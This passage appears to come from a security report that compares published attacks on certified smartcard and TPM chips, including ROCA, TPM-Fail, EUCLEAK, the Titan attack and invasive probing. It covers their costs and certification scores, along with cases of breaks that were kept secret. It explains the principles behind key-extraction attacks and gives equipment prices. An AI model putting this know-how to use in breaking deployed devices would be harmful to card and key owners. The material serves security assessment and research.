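According to the programme of another conference, CCC (2013), many old attacks were possible again with comparatively little effort, including resetting a chip's security fuses and probing individual transistors, and chipmakers could do little about this at the time. *Security of the IC Backside*, nedos's summary of the same talk, claims that attacks from the back of the chip overcome all of a device's countermeasures and also work on the complex processors in smartphones.

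The claim about all countermeasures is too strong. Attacking the chip from the back avoids the mesh, but a needle that reaches the bus this way still picks up encrypted data if the chip encrypts its bus. Chipmakers can also protect the back, and engineers have since built a prototype with a second wire mesh buried there. Investigators are still interested in the technique. van der Biezen (2024) studied it in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, with two supervisors from the Netherlands Forensic Institute.

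### The SLE 66 and its encrypted successor

BSI first certified Infineon's SLE66CLX360PE about three years before Tarnovsky presented his attack on that family of chips. The work took him six to nine months, so the chip resisted a determined specialist for much less time than the dates suggest.

The exposed period was much longer. The chip's certificate remained valid for more than nine years after the talk, and passports and cards can stay in use after their chip's certificate expires.

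Infineon's next design, the SLE 78, encrypts data even inside the processor, where Tarnovsky had found unencrypted instructions on the SLE 66. Infineon describes this as a "fully encrypted data path including encrypted calculation in the CPU" (quoted in Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides). The chip also has two processor cores that check each other, so a fault that affects only one should raise an alarm.

The family received its first certificates in 2010, according to *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a report for the French security company NinjaLab. In the 16 years since, nobody appears to have published a way to read data from the encrypted cores. This is a good record, although an unpublished break is possible.

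Researchers have still extracted secrets from products built on the SLE 78 by exploiting errors in the cryptographic library, a set of ready-made encryption routines that Infineon offers with its chips. The dual core offers little protection against such errors because both cores run the same faulty routine. Encrypting the data does not hide how long a calculation takes.

### ROCA: keys that anyone could factor

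An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, and anyone who can split N back into its primes has the private key. Finding large primes is slow on a smartcard, and Infineon's library apparently took a shortcut to speed it up. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, discovered that all of its primes had the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

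where M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key. Only k and a vary. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together have only 99 bits.

An attacker can guess a, which gives the remainder when p is divided by M, and then compute the rest of p with an algorithm by the mathematician Don Coppersmith. For a 2,048-bit key, a has about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, too many to try. But Coppersmith's algorithm needs less information about p than that remainder provides, so Nemec and colleagues could replace M with one of its smaller divisors. This left about 2³⁴ guesses, according to Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on repairing the country's identity cards.

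Ansper (2017) explained in a talk in Estonia that each guess takes about 200 milliseconds on one processor core. Trying them all would take about 109 years on one core, or 40 days on 1,000 cores. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimate on their public information page, *ROCA*, that renting the computers would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the chip. A test of that key shows within microseconds whether it is vulnerable.

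The faulty code dates from 2012 at the latest, so it went unreported for about five years or longer. Nemec and colleagues estimated that it was in at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and TPMs. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked the flaw to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found 119 more that refer to them. Layered certification spread the problem. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found 77 certified products that depended, directly or through another product, on a single affected Infineon chip.

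Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without seeing the library's code, by noticing odd statistical patterns in a large number of keys that smartcards had generated. They report that Infineon supplied the library to card developers only in compiled form, even for certification. A laboratory evaluating a finished card would therefore have struggled to read the routine, and probably relied on the earlier evaluation of the library.

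### Three leaks in one signature method

TPM-Fail, the Titan attack and EUCLEAK all target ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip draws a fresh secret number k and computes a value r from it. It then combines k with the private key d and a digest of the message, h:

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

The signature consists of r and s, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for even one signature can calculate the private key, d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod n. A few leaked bits of k from each of several signatures can also be enough.

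In TPM-Fail, made public in 2019, k leaked through the time a signature took. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) recovered a private key from an STMicroelectronics TPM with an EAL 4+ certificate after fewer than 40,000 measurements. Recovering a key from Intel's firmware TPM took about 1,300 measurements and less than two minutes. The researchers also stole a server's key over a network by timing 45,000 connections, which required no laboratory equipment or physical access. The remedy is code whose running time does not depend on the secret. Engineers already knew this, but Moghimi and colleagues stress how difficult such code is to get right.

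NinjaLab's attack on Google's Titan, a small device that proves its owner's identity to websites, was published in 2021 and required physical access. Roche reports that the attack took about ten hours with the device and six hours of computing afterwards. Tangem's *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements* puts the cost of the equipment at about $13,000 and notes that opening the case leaves visible damage. The Titan contained a chip from NXP's P5x family, which had last received a certificate in 2015, so the flaw had gone unreported for at least five years. NXP's newer chip families were already slowly replacing the P5x.

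EUCLEAK, published in September 2024, affects newer chips and takes much less time with the device. Roche targeted the YubiKey 5, a Titan-like device that contains an SLE 78. He noticed that Infineon's library took a varying amount of time to calculate k⁻¹. A YubiKey does not let its user choose the private key, so he practised on a smartcard that had a similar chip and let him load keys he knew. The card could also check signatures, which helped him work out what the library was doing, because checking involves no secrets and developers may therefore protect it less.

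Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to hide it. To attack a YubiKey, Roche opened the plastic case and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. The computation then took about a day, and he thought more work on the software would cut that to under an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

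The flaw had been there for 14 years, during which Infineon's chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others. Even at one person-month each, this would be more than six person-years of testing. But laboratories can reuse earlier results and they work from a catalogue of known attacks, so these were not 80 independent searches for new flaws. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this method of computing k⁻¹. He had first looked for a weakness in another part of the signature calculation and found nothing.

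Roche also saw signs of the leak in an Infineon TPM and in the Optiga Trust M, the type of certified chip that Trezor uses in its Safe 3 and Safe 5 wallets. He did not extract a key from either chip or test the attack on any wallet. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, three months after he contacted the company. The patch makes the random number the same length as the values used in the signature. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group has since been asked to reproduce the attack.

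### The intervals compared

The table adds three uncertified chips from earlier sections for comparison. It leaves out TPM-Fail, which has no reliable starting date.

| Product or defence | Starting point | First published break | Time to first break | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV card processors | About 1994 | Repeatedly until 1999 | Under 2 years on average | Operators issued new cards |
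| Active shield, from the front | 1995 | 1999 | 4 years | Makers used more sensor wires |
| Active shield, from the back | 1995 | 2013 | 18 years | Engineers built a prototype rear mesh |
| Infineon SLE66CLX360PE | January 2007 | February 2010 | 3 years | Certificate stayed valid until 2019 |
| Infineon SLE 78, encrypted cores | 2010 | None known | None in 16 years | Attackers used library flaws instead |
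| Infineon RSA library (ROCA) | 2012 or earlier | October 2017 | 5 years or more | Makers issued updates for some devices |
| NXP P5x (Titan) | 2015 or earlier | 2021 | 5 years or more | Newer chips slowly replaced it |
| Infineon ECDSA library (EUCLEAK) | 2010 | September 2024 | 14 years | Patch protects mainly new chips |
| Mifare Classic cipher | 1994 | December 2007 | 14 years | Cards still popular in 2024 |
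| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | August 2024 | By January 2025 | 5 months | Maker revised the chip |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 | July 2025 | 2026 | About 14 months | No later revision reported |

A long interval is good evidence of a chip's strength only if capable people were trying to break the chip throughout. The RP2350, with its glitch detectors, lasted five months, while the far weaker Mifare Classic lasted nearly 14 years. This is mostly because Raspberry Pi invited attacks, whereas Philips kept its cipher secret.

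How long protection lasted also depended on the type of flaw. Attackers had to develop new tools or methods to get past the shield, so it protected chips for some years. The ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws were exploitable as soon as someone found them. A maker can estimate how quickly microscopes and lasers will become cheaper, but it has no similar way to predict when someone will notice a mistake in its software.

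### Why broken chips stay in use

Most secure chips cannot receive a new cryptographic library after they leave the factory, according to Roche. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update older keys, which will stay vulnerable. Roche still advises people to keep using them. An attacker needs physical access to the key and often the owner's password, and the key protects against fake websites that steal passwords, which are a far more common threat.

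Estonia had to repair identity cards that were already in use, because they contained the library with the ROCA flaw. People used the cards for government and private services and for legally binding signatures. Cybernetica estimated that replacing them would take at least a year, because the state would have to choose, program, certify and buy new cards before a limited number of police offices could hand them out. The state instead updated the existing cards remotely to use elliptic-curve keys, which ROCA does not affect.

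This worked because the chips already supported elliptic curves and Estonia already had a remote update system, though one not ready to handle so many cards at once. In November 2017, the article *ROCA* reported that officials had so far seen no evidence of identity theft. Other products had less support. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw also affected a Gemalto smartcard that was no longer sold but still widely used.

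The long life of official documents adds to the problem. *Managing the risk for chip-based documents*, by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, notes that passports and identity cards are usually valid for ten years, while a certificate under the EU scheme lasts at most five. If a government issues a ten-year passport on the day its chip's five-year certificate expires, the chip will be in use until 15 years after certification. Only one defeated defence in the table, the shield with the unguarded back, went longer than that without a published break.

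Certification bodies reassess older chips. *Chain of trust*, by Janovsky and colleagues, reports that those in Germany and the Netherlands require the oldest certificate in a layered product to be re-evaluated every 18 months. It also reports that the number of products depending on an archived certificate declines only slowly. Reassessment can stop a maker from selling more of a weak product as certified, but it does not take units already sold out of use.

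If a reassessment finds an exploitable flaw, the EU scheme archives the old certificate and allows a new one at a lower level or with a narrower scope. This can have severe consequences for a document that must have a valid certificate by law. For example, a card approved for legally binding signatures could lose that status, and signatures it made afterwards would no longer have the same force in court.

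Eurosmart therefore wants governments to be able to keep such documents in use if they assess the risk and take measures to limit it. It points out that EU rules for tachograph cards, which record truck drivers' hours, already treat cards in use differently from cards not yet sold. The industry makes the chips, so it benefits from this position, but Estonia's experience suggests the practical problem is real. Eurosmart also proposes a permanent public register showing whether each certificate is valid, expired or withdrawn, with reports on any vulnerabilities.

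Eurosmart also advises governments to plan for a new generation of chips about every three years. This would shorten the 15 years in the passport example only to 13, because each passport would still be valid for ten.

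## Putting the cost of the breaks on one scale

Makers and attackers both quote prices for breaking chips, but the prices cover different things. Skorobogatov and Anderson paid $38 for parts, a flashgun and a laser pointer. The $200,000 quoted for the Infineon chip that Tarnovsky opened was the price of a completed break. Ledger Donjon's $250,000 is the price of a laboratory that can attack many kinds of chip.

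### Ten attacks compared

The tables below split each of ten attacks into the same components. R marks a figure that researchers or journalists reported, I marks an inference from their reports, and U means unknown. Years are publication years.

| Target | Certificate | Year | Time to first success | Time to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas DS5002FP | U | 1996 | Under 3 months (R) | Up to a day (I) |
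| Infineon SLE 66 PE | AVA_VLA.4 (I) | 2010 | 6 to 9 months (R) | 6 or 7 hours (R) |
| STM32 in Trezor wallets | None (I) | 2019 | U | 5 minutes (R) |
| Microchip ATECC508A | None known (R) | 2020 | Under a month (R) | Under 2 minutes of laser testing (R) |
| Microchip ATECC608A | None known (I) | 2021 | U | U |
| NXP chip in Google Titan | Certified, level unknown (R) | 2021 | U | 10 hours with the device (R) |
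| Infineon SLE 78 in YubiKey 5 | AVA_VAN.5 (I) | 2024 | U | Minutes of recording, a day of computing (R) |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350, voltage glitch | None known (I) | 2025 | Several months (R) | Under an hour (I) |
| Samsung chip in Tangem card | EAL6+ (R) | 2026 | U | 2 hours (R) |
| TROPIC01 | None known (I) | 2026 | 5 weeks (R) | 1 hour (R) |

| Target | Equipment | People and skill | Samples used |
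|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas DS5002FP | $300 of parts, bought (R) | One expert (I) | U |
| Infineon SLE 66 PE | Ion beam and microscopes, partly rented (I) | One expert with years of practice (R) | "Many" (R), number U |
| STM32 in Trezor wallets | Over $100,000 at first, then $100, bought (R) | Expert (R), number U | About 20 devices (R) |
| Microchip ATECC508A | $200,000, bought (R) | One expert (I) | Two destroyed by laser, others ruined (R), total U |
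| Microchip ATECC608A | $200,000, bought (I) | One expert with practice on the ATECC508A (R) | U |
| NXP chip in Google Titan | $13,000, bought (R) | Four people credited (R), experts (I) | U |
| Infineon SLE 78 in YubiKey 5 | €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope, bought (R) | One expert (I) | U |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350, voltage glitch | Under €10,000 (I) | One expert (I) | U |
| Samsung chip in Tangem card | $250,000, bought (R) | Experts (R), number U | Three opened successfully (R), total U |
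| TROPIC01 | Over €30,000 (R) | Two experts (I) | U |

Researchers usually report how quickly they can repeat an attack, but often leave out how long it took to develop. The table has a time to first success for only one of the four certified chips, the Infineon SLE 66 PE. The number of chips used up is also missing in most cases, although it affects both the price and the certification score.

The attacks also differed in what they achieved. Tarnovsky reported reading almost all of a chip's program code, while Ledger Donjon took control of a Tangem card without learning its key.

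### Machines, wages and practice

The purchase price of equipment is part of the cost of setting up a laboratory, while the rental price is closer to the cost of one attack. LinuxSecurity puts the retail price of the microscope used in the Infineon attack at around $70,000, which would pay for 200 hours at the $350 an hour that Tarnovsky quoted to Wilson. The two prices may be for different machines, because Redmondmag calls the focused ion beam (FIB) workstation a type of electron microscope, and other reporters may have made the same mistake.

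If Ledger Donjon's $250,000 of equipment lasts five years and the laboratory uses it 200 days a year, the equipment costs $250 a day. Repeating the two-hour Tangem attack would then cost about $60 in equipment use.

A rental price may also include the operator's skill. ENISA notes that few people can use the most expensive machines efficiently, so a customer without long experience has to hire an operator along with the machine.

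Wages are easy to leave out when the attacker is a student or a salaried researcher. Specialists this scarce probably charge more than $100,000 a year, but at that rate Tarnovsky's six months would cost $50,000 if he worked full time. Two people working for the five weeks that Ledger Donjon took to break the TROPIC01 would cost about $19,000.

Years of earlier practice are harder to quantify. Tarnovsky had already spent years in pay-TV, and CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* describes him as a former US Army computer-security specialist. According to a 2011 follow-up to his talk, on the same page as IOActive's *ST19XL18P* (2012), he spent four of the six months on problems that arise with any chip whose features are smaller than 200 nanometres, such as powering the chip inside the FIB and keeping a needle's electrical load from disturbing it. Analysing the Infineon chip took no more than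 about two months. The follow-up adds that the same techniques apply to chip families from Atmel, NXP and STMicroelectronics.

An experienced attacker can therefore break a new design for much less than a newcomer would spend, though for more than it takes to repeat an old attack. Tarnovsky might have needed two months instead of six. Hériveaux had a similar head start on the ATECC608A. ENISA tells evaluators to rate an attack as if outsiders had carried out all of it, so that a laboratory's in-house procedures do not lower the score.

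### The work before the last attempt

The shortest times in the table cover only the end of an attack. Hériveaux needed under two minutes of testing to get the secret from a fresh ATECC508A, but that excludes opening the package and the weeks he spent finding the right settings. Ledger Donjon reports an average of one hour for the two laser faults on the TROPIC01, but its two hours for the Tangem card include preparation, so the card was not necessarily twice as hard to attack.

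For *A Side Journey to Titan*, Roche, Lomne and colleagues (2021) spent about six hours recording the chip's emissions during 6,000 signatures, another six processing the recordings, and half an hour searching for the key. An attacker would need the device for ten hours, six to make the recordings and about four to open it and set up the measurement.

IOActive's figure for the ST19XL18P, an STMicroelectronics smartcard chip certified at EAL4+, is even less complete. IOActive's analysts found the unencrypted data bus in an hour and a half, but that excludes the time it took to get images of every layer. They report where the bus was but no data read from it.

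Failed attempts also belong in the price. When chips are interchangeable, the average cost of one success is

cost per success = (chip + preparation + machine time + wages) / chance of success

For the Infineon chip, six and a half hours at $350 an hour come to $2,275, and wages at $50 an hour add $325. The chip itself cost pennies. Each opened chip would cost $2,600 if every attempt succeeded, or $5,200 if half failed.

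Most of the repeat times also come from the team that developed the attack, but the certification scheme assumes that a different attacker follows a script. Having another team start from the published research is a better test. Kondziela's team set out to do this in late 2024 with the YubiKey attack.

### Chips with different feature sizes

The ST19XL18P has 350-nanometre features. By 2019 most smartcards had features of about 90 nanometres, which allows roughly (350/90)², or 15, times as much circuitry in the same area. IOActive's hour and a half is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to attack a newer chip. Chips with smaller features also run at lower voltages, and their wires are harder to reach without causing a short circuit.

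Shrinking a chip's features does less to stop attackers who don't touch the wires. Ledger Donjon attacked the TROPIC01 with a laser spot about 5 micrometres wide, many times the width of a modern transistor. Hériveaux used a spot of about 3 micrometres on the ATECC608A and found that he didn't need to aim it precisely. Roche recorded the YubiKey's emissions without touching its wiring. Feature size therefore matters most when comparing attacks that use needles or a focused ion beam (FIB).

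The design also matters. According to the follow-up to Tarnovsky's talk, Infineon based the SLE 66 PE on a 600-nanometre design from around 1998. The newer chip still had an orderly layout, with only three layers of metal under the shield in the areas of interest to an attacker. The follow-up also criticises an STMicroelectronics chip, certified at EAL6+, for a coarse shield with wires almost a micrometre wide, which shows that a small feature size does not guarantee a fine shield.

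### A score for the 2010 break

No laboratory has published a certification score for Tarnovsky's attack, so the score below is this report's unofficial estimate, based on ENISA's current table and the published accounts of the attack.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
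| Samples | Unknown: 0 to 3 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | n/a |
| Subtotal | 15 to 18 | 13 |

The total is 28 to 31, and a chip needs 31 to pass at AVA_VAN.5. It reaches 31 only if Tarnovsky used more than 100 chips. He told Wilson that he used many, but gave no number.

Some of the other entries are debatable. The two months of work on the Infineon chip earn 5 points for time. Counting all six months could earn 6 and raise the total to 29 to 32, although ENISA intends the row for more than four months to be used for extrapolated results. Tarnovsky combined hardware and software skills, so an evaluator might award 7 points for "multiple expert" in identification, raising the original total to 30 to 33. However, ENISA reserves that rating for very specific cases. For exploitation, "expert" is reasonable even with a complete script,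 because the second attacker still has to operate a FIB.

The equipment rating makes the largest difference, because it depends on whether the FIB was a high-end or a low-end machine. Tarnovsky's slides advise attackers to find access to a FIB workstation but do not name a model. If his machine counted as specialised, equipment would earn 3 points for identification and 4 for exploitation:

| Rating of the ion beam | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
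|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | 15 to 18 | 13 | 28 to 31 |
| Specialised | 13 to 16 | 11 | 24 to 27 |

A rating of 24 points would mean the attack contradicts even the certificate of the SLB 9635 TPM, which claims resistance to attackers of moderate potential. Infineon had promoted that TPM as the first certified both under Common Criteria and by the Trusted Computing Group.

However, another ENISA rule could cancel the reduction. If an attack needs clearly different sets of specialised equipment for distinct steps, evaluators rate them together as bespoke. Tarnovsky needed a FIB to get through the shield and needles to read the bus, so an evaluator could reasonably put the total back at 28 to 31. If the evaluator considered the equipment too similar to rate as bespoke, the rules would add 1 point instead.

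On today's scale, the attack probably rates below "high", which would contradict the smartcard chip's top-level certificate. But the margin is small, and it depends on two unreported details, the number of chips used and the model of one machine.

### What has become cheaper

*Low-Cost Chip Microprobing*, a 2012 paper by Maier and Nohl of the German security research company SRLabs, described a bench for probing chips that cost €2,420. They wanted more people to be able to examine devices that manufacturers were increasingly locking down in hardware. An old optical microscope cost €2,000, a needle positioner €300, and parts for a stage and an amplifier €120. The total was about a third of the $10,000 that Kömmerling and Kuhn had given in 1999 as an upper limit for a second-hand bench.

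The main drawback was that the needle had to fit into a 2-millimetre gap under the microscope, whereas a purpose-built microscope leaves 2 centimetres. Maier and Nohl concluded that cheap tools were enough for simple controllers but that smartcards required a FIB, so the cost had fallen mainly for chips that were already cheap to attack.

Such a bench can still lower the certification score of an attack carried out with it. Probing workstations normally count as specialised equipment, but one this cheap could count as standard, which would take 4 points off the score.

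FIB rental also appears to have become cheaper. It cost about $100 an hour by 2020, down from $350 if Tarnovsky's quotation was for rental. At the lower price, the machine time needed to repeat the Infineon attack would cost $600 to $700. Buying a used machine may be harder than renting one, since ENISA says that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market. ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings periodically as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper and easier to obtain.

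Smaller features raise the price of invasive attacks, because they require better machines and more careful work, but they do not rule out probing. In *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a 2013 talk on 25 years of smartcard attacks, Infineon employees Janke and Laackmann showed a station that could touch signals on chips with features below 65 nanometres, typically with five needles at once. They also suggested that attackers might one day build their own circuits on the back of a target chip. Either method would cost far more than the SRLabs bench.

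### Where AI tools could save time

None of the attacks in the tables comes with a measurement of how much time AI tools saved. Ledger Donjon does not mention such tools in its two reports from 2026, though its researchers may have used them. The best available way to estimate the time saved is to look at what kind of work takes up an attacker's time.

Better software could shorten the image analysis. IOActive spent most of its hour and a half on the ST19XL18P aligning the layers, and the researchers who reconstructed the Mifare cipher traced about 1,500 connections by hand. Tarnovsky and Nohl were already presenting semi-automated circuit reconstruction in 2011, in *Reviving smart card analysis*, but somebody still has to prepare and photograph the chip.

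AI tools could also help an attacker find weaknesses in a chip's code once they have it. For example, such a tool might quickly find an inconsistency like the TROPIC01's single comparison. On a closed chip, the attacker first has to extract the code, which may be most of the work.

Software could choose more promising settings in a search for useful faults and so destroy fewer chips. It might save little time, because Hériveaux's automated search on the ATECC508A took only one day of the weeks he spent on the chip.

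Machine learning is already an established tool for side-channel attacks, and ENISA lists it among the methods evaluators must consider. To learn how a chip's emissions depend on its secrets, the software needs training on a copy of the chip whose secrets the attacker already knows. ENISA warns that an attacker might train it on a "sibling product", a similar chip sold with fewer protections. NinjaLab took a similar shortcut when it studied a Feitian A22 smartcard before attacking the YubiKey, though it did not rely on that kind of training.

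The breakdown of Tarnovsky's six months suggests that AI tools may help an experienced laboratory more than a newcomer. Even if the tools had eliminated his two months of analysis, he would still have needed four months to solve the physical problems. A laboratory that had already solved those problems would save nearly all of its remaining time.

If AI tools cut identification of the Infineon attack to between a day and a week, its time score would fall from 5 to 2 and its total from 28–31 to 25–28. If they also let a proficient attacker do the expert's part of identification, the total would fall to 22–25. The second assumption is doubtful for an attack that requires a FIB.

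### The price of a first break and of a repeat

Reported times to a first successful attack on dedicated security chips range from under a month to nine months. One month of an expert's wages plus a bench like the one used in the Titan attack would cost about $21,000. Buying a $250,000 laboratory and paying two experts for six months would cost $350,000. A reasonable range for a first break is therefore about $20,000 to $350,000, if the attackers already have the necessary skill.

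The low end of the range combines figures from different attacks, and the quickest first breaks were of chips with no known certificate. Breaking the only certified chip in the tables with a reported time took six to nine months and, according to Redmondmag, about $200,000 in 2010. This is too little evidence to estimate the typical cost of breaking a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5. Hériveaux estimates that invasive attacks usually take many months and can require equipment worth millions of dollars, so an attacker who buys everything new could spend more than the range suggests.

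Repeating an attack on another chip generally takes a few minutes to ten hours with the device, sometimes followed by up to a day of computing. With wages at $50 an hour, this costs roughly $100 to $3,000 per successful attempt for someone who has the method and access to the equipment. Hériveaux gives a similar range for semi-invasive attacks, from a few minutes to a day.

These ranges cover only chips that someone has broken. The Cambridge group spent five years looking for a way through the IBM 4758's hardware without finding one, so the cost of a first break of that hardware is unknown.

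## Breaks that were never published

Some attackers break a secure chip and tell nobody, which makes chips look stronger than they are. The published record also leaves out some failed attempts, so attackers look more successful than they are. An assessor has to allow for both, and the right allowance depends on who was likely to attack the chip.

### Who keeps a break secret

Evaluation laboratories are paid to attack high-security chips, often before the chips go on sale. They report their findings to the maker and the certification body under confidentiality terms. If an attack succeeds, the maker can repair the chip and submit it again, and the certificate describes only the version that passed. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to stay silent, because one that publicised its customers' failures would soon have no customers. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* warns that a sensible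 vendor will choose whichever laboratory is most lenient.

Chipmakers can also know about a weakness long before their customers do. According to Anderson, smartcard makers had known since the 1980s that power analysis was possible in theory, and had patented some crude countermeasures. The patents were public, but few buyers would have read them, and most presumably learned of the problem from Kocher's announcement in 1998.

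A competitor that opens a rival's chip also has reasons to keep quiet. Announcing a break could provoke a lawsuit or hostile scrutiny of its own chips. A safer option is to give samples to a university, as friendly manufacturers did with the Cambridge group.

Pirates and fraudsters keep their methods secret, but the cards they make eventually reveal that a chip has been broken. The first large fraud reported to involve a cloned smartcard took place in early 1995. The perpetrator copied a card that gave Portuguese farmers a rebate on fuel, and petrol stations registered other sales to the copies in return for a share of the proceeds. The proceeds were reportedly about $30 million. Pay-TV operators could also find counterfeit cards on the market, even if they did not know how the pirates had made them.

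Forensic firms can sell the police access to locked devices only until the manufacturer repairs the flaw, so they have little reason to publish it. Intelligence agencies have even less reason, because a target who hears of the attack may switch to another device. Some government techniques do become public later. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* described a recently declassified method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, for reading the state of transistors through the back of a chip with an infrared laser. Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues demonstrated their own attack through the back of a chip 17 years later.

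### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an encryption chip that would let the FBI decrypt anything its users encrypted. The chip had to conceal its cipher and a key that all Clipper chips shared. According to Anderson, its promoters claimed it could withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary".

The factory made the chips from an unclassified design, then fused tiny links inside each one to create the secret cipher and the chip's own key. The link material was hard to see under a microscope. Designers also scattered oscillators over the surface to confuse anyone measuring the chip's emissions.

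Anderson and Kuhn wrote that they were "reliably informed" that at least one US chipmaker had reverse-engineered Clipper shortly after its launch. They did not name the company or their informant, or say whether the company recovered the cipher, the shared key or only the circuit. An anonymous report is weak evidence by itself, but Anderson and Kuhn had also studied published electron-microscope pictures of the link technology. They concluded that, with enough effort, someone could recover the secrets by cutting the chip into sections. The Cambridge team had already used this method on obscure features of other chips.

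The attack that publicly discredited Clipper worked without opening the chip. Clipper attached a field to each message that let the FBI recover the key, and protected that field with a 16-bit checksum. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user could keep trying keys until a useless field passed the check. Anderson tried repeatedly to obtain a Clipper chip and never could. A list of published breaks would therefore show Clipper's physical protection as undefeated, although outside researchers may never have had a chip to test.

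### The lawsuits against NDS

Lawsuits can expose a hidden break because a court can compel companies to produce documents and witnesses. The Register's *Who killed ITV Digital?* (2012) lists six pay-TV companies that sued NDS, the security company controlled by News Corp. that had employed Tarnovsky. The companies accused NDS of helping pirates attack rival systems, but only one of the suits reached a verdict.

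The French group Canal+, which made a competing card, sued NDS in March 2002. *News Corp accused of secretly breaking TV copy-protection scheme* (McCullagh, 2002) circulated a news report that quoted the complaint. Canal+ alleged that an NDS laboratory in Israel had extracted the code from its card in 1998, using expensive machinery to examine the card electrically and optically. NDS then allegedly sent the code to California with instructions to publish it, and it appeared on a website used by counterfeiters in March 1999. Canal+ estimated its losses at over $1 billion. NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless" (Next TV, *Canal Plus*).

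No court ruled on whether these allegations were true. News Corp. bought Telepiu, an Italian broadcaster, from Canal+'s parent company, and the two sides agreed to end the case as part of the deal (Next TV's *News Corp. Buys Telepiu*). The Spanish broadcaster Sogecable also sued, but a judge dismissed its amended complaint in August 2004 and the company did not file another, according to a stock-market filing by NDS (2005).

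Two NDS employees reverse-engineered a card used by the American broadcaster EchoStar and wrote an internal report on its vulnerabilities. In December 2000 an unknown person posted online a method for reverse-engineering the card, and EchoStar replaced its cards at a cost of $94.6 million. EchoStar blamed NDS for the posting and sued. The case went to trial in 2008, after the parties had questioned roughly 81 witnesses. These facts come from an order by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008).

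The jury found that NDS was not responsible. It did find that NDS had intercepted EchoStar's signal without permission, in a test that Tarnovsky carried out after reading online that people could reprogram another company's cards to receive EchoStar. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) described this as a single, incidental interception. EchoStar had sought nearly $2 billion and won less than $2,000. The court ruled that NDS had won the case in practice and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees.

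The case establishes that a competitor had studied a card in use and recorded its weaknesses in a private report, but it does not prove that NDS leaked its rival's secrets. A search of research papers would not have found the report.

### The leaked talk on TPMs

In March 2015, The Intercept (2015) published documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden about the "Jamboree", a secret annual CIA-sponsored conference where government-funded researchers presented ways to defeat the security of commercial products.

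A talk on TPMs was scheduled for 16 March 2010, six weeks after Tarnovsky presented his attack on the Infineon chip. The Intercept published the abstract as *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015). The presenters had used publicly known power-analysis attacks against the RSA encryption in TPMs from five manufacturers. They also promised results from measuring a TPM's electromagnetic emissions while it was still on the motherboard.

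A further attack, "entirely new" and unpublished, revealed information about an RSA private key from a single recording. It targeted a common shortcut that speeds up RSA by calculating separately with each of the two secret primes. The presenters also described altering data used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, so that software would not detect changes to the program that starts the computer. A spy could use this to hide malicious software in that program.

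The Intercept wrote that the researchers had boasted of being able to extract BitLocker's encryption keys. Schneier (2015), in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, found the abstract much less definitive. Power analysis works only while the chip is running, so he did not think the abstract showed that the NSA could recover the key from the encrypted drive alone. This limit gives less protection when a whole laptop is stolen, because the thief has the TPM as well as the drive and can switch the computer on.

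The abstract does not name the five manufacturers, give the TPMs' certificates, or make clear whether the presenters recovered a full key from every TPM. It is good evidence that people working for US intelligence were attacking TPMs and had at least one method unknown to outsiders. It only partly supports Charette's guess that government agencies could match Tarnovsky's work, because the talk was about side channels, not getting through a shield.

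Other talks concerned a key that Apple built into every processor of the same model. Extracting it from one iPhone 4 would have helped an attacker decrypt the system software of every iPhone 4 and every first-generation iPad. In 2011 researchers presented two ways to get the key: measuring the chip's emissions and power use, and taking the chip apart. The documents do not show how well either worked.

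According to the leaked budget, a project to defeat commercial security products received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. It aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 security products by the end of 2013. If a year's funding had all gone to that goal, it would have averaged $700,000 per product, twice the upper estimate for the cost of a first break. But the project also had other work, and the budget does not show how many of the 50 products were chips.

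Even so, agencies may not be able to open everything. The researchers complained in 2011 that the intelligence agencies were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them already public. Agencies also bypass the chip. According to Anderson, British intelligence obtained the keys of millions of SIM cards by hacking Gemalto, the company that loaded the keys.

### Failures that nobody writes up

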